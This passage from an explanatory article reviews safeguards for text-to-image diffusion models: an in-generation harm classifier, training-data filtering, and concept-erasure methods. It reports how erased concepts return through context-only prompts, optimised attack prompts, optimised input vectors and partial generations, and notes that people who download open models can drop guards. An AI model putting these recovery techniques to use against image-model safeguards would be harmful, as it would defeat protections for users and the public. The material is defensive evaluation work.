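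The results are only indirect evidence about implicitly adversarial prompts. A prompt that describes a risky picture will usually mention what makes it risky, and the researchers did not select prompts for harmless wording. They also trained InGuard on prompts from the same process that produced the test and did not cover hateful images.

### Cost, delay and open models

A conventional image filter can reject a picture only after the system has finished generating it. In the *InGuard* tests, generating one picture took about 5 to 28 seconds on an Nvidia data-centre chip. Stopping generation halfway avoids 50 to 56 percent of the denoising steps.

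The overall saving is much smaller if few requests are harmful. If InGuard stopped one request in 1,000 halfway, it would save only about 0.05 percent of all denoising steps, but the classifier would still have to run on every request. The edit also adds work, because the system encodes a risky prompt again for each of its tokens. The researchers counted skipped steps but did not measure how long users waited, so it is unclear whether InGuard makes an ordinary request faster or slower.

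Each new image model also needs its own detector, because the latent's numbers mean different things in different models. Generating 50,000 training pictures at 5 to 28 seconds each would take one chip about 3 to 16 days. The researchers reduced this time by first training the detector on ordinary photographs, which they could convert to latents in a fraction of a second each. For one model, training on 5,000 generated pictures after this step gave almost the same F1 score as training on 20,000 without it.

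InGuard attaches to the software that runs the image model and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a company that hosts an open model can add the guard without retraining. But someone who downloads the same model can run it without the guard or an image filter, which leaves only the safeguards in the weights. Some researchers have legitimate reasons to remove such checks, such as those who switched off Stable Diffusion's safety filter for the experiments with synthetic training pictures.

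## Removing a concept from the model

An image filter can block a picture of a horse, but the model can still draw one. A company that wants a model that can't draw horses can remove pictures of them from the training data or change the model after training.

### Filtering the training data

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI removed pictures that its classifiers identified as graphically violent or sexual. It started with a few hundred labelled examples for each category, then had people label more pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. It chose thresholds that would catch as many harmful pictures as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of those pictures did not break OpenAI's rules. The company accepted the loss because teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something.

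To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on all the data produced more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased too.

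The company corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A small classifier estimated whether a picture $i$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and the picture's weight was

$$w(i) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid i)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid i)}$$

If the classifier gave a probability of 0.8 that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the picture counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered version. However, weights can only strengthen what is left, so they cannot restore jockeys if a filter removes every picture of one.

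### Building a harmful picture from harmless parts

Because these filters check pictures instead of captions, they can also remove associations. In the earlier invented example, 95 of 100 jockey pictures showed a horse. A filter that removed every picture of a horse would leave only the other five, so the model would learn that jockeys appear without horses.

The model might still draw a horse by combining features of donkeys and zebras with a description of the differences. Friedrich and colleagues' model still drew unsafe images after training on data without any pictures labelled unsafe. Descriptions of forbidden things also still worked on DALL·E 2 after OpenAI filtered its training data. Both results fit the idea that models combine harmless parts, but the filters may also have missed some harmful pictures. An experiment that removed a harmless concept, such as horses, and had people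 check that no horse remained in the data would distinguish between the two explanations.

Filtering has to happen before training, so a company that finds a problem in a finished model would have to train it again. Concept erasure is meant to make retraining unnecessary.

### Three families of concept erasure

Fine-tuning methods train the model further so that it stops drawing the target. One of the best known is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on concept erasure, the edited denoiser learns to respond to the target's name $c$ with the estimate

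$$\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)$ is the original model's estimate with an empty prompt, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. This is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed, so the edited model learns to move away from whatever the word "horse" makes more likely. Two later methods, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, also search for inputs that bring the concept back and train the model to resist them.

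Closed-form editing changes the weights in one calculation, without further training. It usually alters the cross-attention matrices that turn a prompt's vectors into keys and values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, describe how a method called UCE chooses the change $\Delta$ to such a matrix $W$:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert (W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_* \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta C_0 \rVert^2$$

The columns of $C_1$ are vectors for the concepts to erase, those of $C_*$ for their replacements, and those of $C_0$ for the concepts to keep. For example, the first term makes "horse" produce the keys and values that "animal" produced before. The second term limits how much the keys and values change for the concepts to keep.

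Methods in the third family intervene during generation without changing the weights. Besides Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) and SAFREE, they include SEOT, which alters the prompt's vectors, and SAeUron, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This second network represents the denoiser's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. SAeUron finds the features that respond to the target and sets them to zero. In principle this could remove a horse whichever words had suggested it, because the features belong to the denoiser and not to the prompt. As with InGuard, someone running an open model can leave this step out.

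### Why an erased concept comes back

Wang and colleagues tested ESD with the target's name as the only training prompt. That training did not cover "jockey", so the word can still make the model draw a horse, which is called indirect recovery. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew a horse after different methods had erased the concept.

| Method | Horse drawn when named | Horse drawn from context alone |
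|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 75.5% |
| SAeUron | 22.0% | 39.5% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 33.5% |
| SalUn (fine-tuning) | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.5% | 23.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 7.5% |

After every edit, the context words produced horses more often than the word "horse" did. With AdvUnlearn, nearly a quarter of the pictures from prompts about jockeys, saddles and polo still contained a horse, but a company that tested only prompts that name the horse would find almost none.

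Erasing a concept can even appear to make the model produce it more often from context. The unedited model produced butterflies from context in 12.2 percent of pictures, and this rose to 37.3 percent after a fine-tuning method called EraseDiff was used to erase them. The classifier may explain part of the increase, because it had separate labels for several kinds of butterfly. A picture that it would have labelled a monarch before the erasure might now count as a plain butterfly.

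*AEGIS* reports a related gap after ESD erased the word "nudity". The model's noise estimates changed considerably for that word and a close synonym but much less for three related words, so much of the concept remained in the model.

### The theorem of Wang and colleagues

More aggressive erasure should reduce indirect recovery, but it may also damage similar concepts such as donkeys. Wang and colleagues argue that this damage is unavoidable when concepts overlap inside the model, and they derive a lower bound on the damage.

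They call an erasure ε-robust if the edited model draws the target with a probability of at most ε for every possible prompt. This is a strict requirement, since it covers the jockey prompt and garbled strings as well as the word "horse". The preservation error, γ, is a limit on how far the activations for other concepts move on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\big\lVert \hat{\Phi}(p) - \Phi(p) \big\rVert \le \gamma$$

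Here $p$ is a prompt for a concept other than the target, and $\Phi(p)$ and $\hat{\Phi}(p)$ are its activations before and after the edit. A γ of 0 means the edit didn't change these activations.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that a small change in the activations makes only a small change in the picture, so that the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times the distance the activations move. The second is that a robust erasure moves the activations of every target prompt by at least some minimum distance. The argument then has three steps:

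1. Before the edit, a horse prompt draws a horse with probability 1. Afterwards the probability is at most ε, so it has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By the first assumption, the activations have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
2. A share κ of the horse's region also belongs to other concepts. A donkey prompt in the shared part has to move as well, because the edit displaces everything there.
3. If at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts lie in the shared part, the average movement over all of those prompts is at least κ times the distance in the first step.

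This gives the limit

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

For example, with κ = 0.8, ε = 0.05 and L = 2,

$$\gamma \ge \frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{2} = 0.38$$

No method could then keep the average movement below 0.38. The limit would fall to 0.2 if the horse were allowed to appear half the time, or to 0.095 if the concept were less entangled, with κ = 0.2. If κ is above 0, ε and γ can't both be 0, so no method can achieve both perfect erasure and perfect preservation.

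The value of 2 for $L$ is illustrative. Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of prompts on the unedited model and found that an $L$ of 0.174 was large enough to cover all of them, which would raise the limit in the example to about 4.4. From STEREO's effect on neighbouring concepts, they inferred an $L$ of about 0.0034, which would raise the limit to about 220. They used different layers and different ways of averaging for the two estimates, so these distances aren't comparable. The formula is more useful for showing how the limit depends on κ and ε than for predicting the amount of damage.

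The third step is the weakest part of the proof. Wang and colleagues state in an appendix that it needs a further assumption: at least a share κ of the prompts for all other concepts must lie in the overlap. But κ is a share of the horse's region, not of those prompts. The horse has seven neighbours among the 64 other labels in the main test. If only prompts for neighbours can lie in the overlap, at most 11 percent of all the prompts do, far below the estimated κ of 0.81. The assumption is more plausible if the average covers only the neighbours, as it does in most of the experiments.

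The first step has a smaller gap. The proof puts a prompt in the horse's region if its picture shows a horse, and treats that outcome as certain. For a jockey prompt that produces a horse three times in four, the required movement would be smaller. Wang and colleagues also tested the first assumption only by comparing different prompts in the unedited model, whereas the proof compares the same prompt before and after an edit.

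Weaker assumptions are enough to show that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. Given the two main assumptions, they are incompatible whenever some prompts for other concepts lie in the shared region.

### Tests on thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, erasing dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles one at a time. To measure damage, they prompted the edited model for neighbouring concepts and checked how often a classifier recognised them. They then compared this rate with the unedited model's. A score of 100 means no loss. The table gives averages over the five targets, except that SAeUron's average covers only the four animals.

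| Method | Family | Target gone when named | Indirect recovery | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0% | 58.7% | 100 |
| UCE | Closed-form | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6 |
| SEOT | During generation | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1 |
| ESD | Fine-tuning | 80.7% | 20.9% | 80.6 |
| EraseDiff | Fine-tuning | 79.4% | 17.4% | 73.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | During generation | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7 |
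| SAeUron | During generation | 78.4% | 27.6% | 59.0 |
| SLD | During generation | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Fine-tuning | 93.7% | 12.8% | 58.4 |
| RECE | Closed-form | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning | 98.5% | 3.5% | 18.0 |

STEREO's 98.5 percent is the average of its results for the five targets, although the paper's summary gives 99.8. The other two methods, CPE and TRUST, use fine-tuning designed to protect other concepts. When prompts named the target, CPE removed it from 99.6 percent of pictures and scored 71.9 for its neighbours, while TRUST removed it from 94.2 percent and scored 76.4. No method averaged both more than 90 percent removal on these prompts and a score above 80 for the target's neighbours.

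The trade-off between blocking indirect recovery and preserving neighbouring concepts is clearest in STEREO and SEOT. STEREO left only 3.5 percent indirect recovery but scored 18.0 for preservation, whereas SEOT scored 85.1 but left 24.5 percent. This pair exaggerates the trade-off, because SLD and RECE each beat STEREO on both measures, and UCE beat SEOT on both. Moving from UCE to SLD lowers preservation by about 30 points and indirect recovery by 10 percentage points. UCE's results varied so widely across its five targets that nearly all of its indirect recovery must have come from one of them.

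Using sparse features did not avoid the problem either. SAeUron preserved concepts neighbouring horses and cats well, with scores of 82 and 86, but scored only 4 for those neighbouring dogs. It also had the highest average indirect recovery in the table.

### What the damage scores count

Some of the measured damage is what thorough erasure should cause. The neighbours of "dog" in this test were puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers, which are all dogs, so STEREO's score of 1.8 for them is close to the ideal result for a model with dogs erased. Four of the seven neighbours of "horse" (mare, stallion, foal and pony) are also horses.

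The castle is a better test because its neighbours, such as a palace or a cathedral, are different kinds of building. STEREO scored only 32 for these neighbours, while AdvUnlearn scored 83 and left just 1 percent indirect recovery. AdvUnlearn thus came fairly close to erasing one concept and keeping the others, as the theorem would allow for a concept with a κ of 0.27. STEREO could also damage concepts much further away than the neighbours. After it erased horses, its score for unrelated things fell to 27.

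Wang and colleagues predict that removing a concept does more damage when its κ is higher. STEREO's scores fit this prediction, falling steadily from 32 for castles to 1.8 for dogs, but the many dog breeds in the test probably explain part of the drop. For five more targets, from snakes (κ = 0.37) to cars (0.83), the average score over four methods fell only from 65.0 to 58.8.

Results from other models partly support this. After ESD erased cats from SDXL, neighbouring concepts kept 90.9 percent of their recognition rate, compared with 85.0 percent after it erased castles and 77.1 percent after dogs. This matches the order of κ in that model. In FLUX, where Wang and colleagues could not measure κ usefully, neighbours kept only 36 to 41 percent of their recognition rate after erasure with ESD, while unrelated concepts kept at least 95 percent.

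The researchers also measured how far the neighbours' activations moved. For STEREO, the distance divided by κ was nearly the same for all five targets, which they take as a sign that STEREO operates close to the theoretical limit. But four of the five are animals with similar values of κ, so the pattern depends heavily on the fifth, the castle. AdvUnlearn erased cats more completely than STEREO and moved their neighbours less than half as far. If one value of $L$ applied to both methods, STEREO would be well above the limit. The theorem allows $L$ to differ between edited models, but then we can't use it to tell which method is closer to its limit.

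Wang and colleagues list three cases of clean erasure among the methods for which they give results for each target: SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castles, and ESD on snakes. Castles and snakes are the targets with the lowest κ. But they judge erasure here only by prompts that name the target. Of the three, only AdvUnlearn also nearly eliminated indirect recovery. SEOT reduced the indirect recovery of castles only from 9.5 to 6.5 percent, and ESD left that of snakes at 6.8 percent, slightly above the original 6.0.

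All ten targets were objects, including animals, plants, buildings and vehicles. Wang and colleagues say they did not test harmful concepts, artistic styles or people's identities, so extending the results to nudity or violence is an inference. Overlap is plausible for nudity, which resembles swimwear, sculpture and medical illustration. Violence may behave differently because it often depends on what people in the picture are doing, not on a single kind of object. Estimating κ for these concepts would be a first step and requires only the unedited model.

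### Methods that claim both robustness and preservation

*AEGIS* proposes a fine-tuning method of the same name that is meant to improve on the usual trade-off. The paper attributes this trade-off partly to the choice of what to train against. If training moves the model away from one word, related words for the same concept can keep their effect. AEGIS therefore searches for a vector near the centre of the whole concept and trains the model to move away from that. To limit the damage, it reduces the part of each training step that would move the weights further from their original values.

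In the main test, researchers erased the concept of nudity from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and then tried three sets of prompts from automated attacks. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better.

| Method | First attack | Second attack | Third attack | Distance from real pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% | 83.1% | 16.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 80.1% | 64.8% | 59.9% | 19.3 |
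| STEREO | 45.8% | 14.1% | 7.0% | 18.3 |
| SalUn | 19.9% | 11.3% | 7.0% | 33.6 |
| AEGIS | 12.1% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 17.4 |

AEGIS was the most robust of the methods compared and hardly changed general picture quality. But the quality measure covers ordinary pictures, few of which resemble nudity. STEREO also looks harmless by this measure, although it badly damaged neighbouring concepts in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Those tests erased concepts other than nudity, so STEREO may have done less damage when it erased nudity. Testing AEGIS on swimwear and sculpture would show whether it avoids the trade-off or causes damage that the general measure misses.

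The attack prompts also differ from implicitly adversarial ones because a program had optimised them against a model. A smaller experiment in *AEGIS* comes closer to testing implicit prompts, using unoptimised prompts that had always produced nudity from the original model. Models edited with ESD still produced nudity for 20.4 percent of these prompts, and those edited with AdvUnlearn did so for 15.5 percent. Adding AEGIS's new training target reduced these figures to 6.4 and 1.4 percent. It is unclear how many of the prompts mention nudity outright.

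SPEED, the closed-form method of Li and colleagues, approaches the problem from the other side. It permits only changes that leave the listed concepts exactly as they were:

$$\Delta C_0 = 0$$

Each independent concept on the list removes one direction in which the edit can change the matrix. Prompt vectors in Stable Diffusion v1.4 have 768 dimensions, so 700 independent concepts would leave only 68 directions for the erasure. SPEED therefore drops concepts that the erasure would hardly affect and adds slight variations of the rest.

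Li and colleagues erased cartoon characters and artists' styles and measured the effect on similar characters and styles. When they erased Van Gogh's style, pictures in Monet's style changed much less than with UCE. Their distance from the original pictures was 16.9, compared with 40.5 for UCE. Li and colleagues also erased 100 celebrities at once in 5 seconds. A face classifier then recognised those celebrities in 5.9 percent of the new pictures, down from 90.2 percent. It still recognised 85.5 percent of other celebrities, down from 89.7 percent, compared with only 20.9 percent after erasure with UCE.

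This is good evidence that an edit can spare similar concepts, but the celebrity prompts named their targets, so they didn't test prompts that only imply the target. SPEED's protection could preserve an indirect route to the target. If "jockey" is on the list of concepts to keep, its keys and values stay unchanged, including any features of a horse they contain. Leaving "jockey" off the list might block that route but could also damage pictures of jockeys. Keeping the listed concepts unchanged therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the target to disappear for every prompt and counts changes to all other concepts.

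### Whether the knowledge is really gone

A model that no longer draws a horse on request may still be able to draw one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from the concept but leaves the knowledge intact, from destruction, where the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept under any circumstances. They tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles.

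One test was a search for an input vector that would bring the erased concept back. In another, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 generation steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the concept. Gradient ascent is a simple method that trains the model to get worse at drawing the target.

| Method | Named in the prompt | Optimised vector | Finishing a half-made picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
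|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

With ordinary prompts, all five methods look successful. The other tests show that UCE, ESD and RECE mostly steer the model away from the concept rather than removing it. A model treated with STEREO resists optimised vectors but still finishes about a fifth of the half-made pictures. Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept, but it and STEREO do the most damage to unrelated concepts.

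The partly generated images are particularly relevant to indirect recovery. If "jockey" produces the rough shape of a crouching rider, the denoiser may complete the horse underneath without help from the prompt. Erasure that changes only how the model responds to words might not prevent this. However, recovering the concept is easier in this test than in the jockey case, because the original model had already begun to draw the target.

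Lu and colleagues also added random noise between steps, which let the generation process move further from its usual path. The edited ESD model then produced the target in 30.7 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for ordinary prompts. They ran this test several times and kept the picture that best matched the target, so some of the increase comes from the extra attempts.

These tests require control over how the model runs, and some also require the original model, so they provide little evidence of what a customer of an online service could do with ordinary prompts. They matter more when a company publishes only the edited version of a model, because people who download it can search for the missing concept for as long as they like.

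### Comparing what each study tested

The results seem to conflict partly because the researchers erased different things and measured different kinds of damage.

| Work | Erased concepts | How the researchers looked for them | What they checked for damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Ten kinds of object | Prompts with the name, and prompts with only its context | Neighbouring and unrelated concepts |
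| *AEGIS* | Nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches | Mainly optimised prompts | General picture quality and match with the prompt |
| Li and colleagues (SPEED) | Cartoon characters, art styles, celebrities | Mainly prompts with the name | Similar concepts and ordinary captions |
| Lu and colleagues | Ten objects and three art styles | Prompts with the name, optimised inputs, partial pictures and added noise | Unrelated concepts |

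AEGIS provides the best evidence of robustness for a harmful concept, and SPEED provides the best evidence that similar concepts can survive an edit. But none of the results described here comes from a test that targeted a harmful concept, used prompts that only suggest it, and checked the effect on neighbouring concepts. A company relying on erasure would need all three. It would also have to decide in advance which neighbouring concepts to keep. For example, removing dogs should also remove labradors, but removing nudity should probably leave medical illustrations intact.
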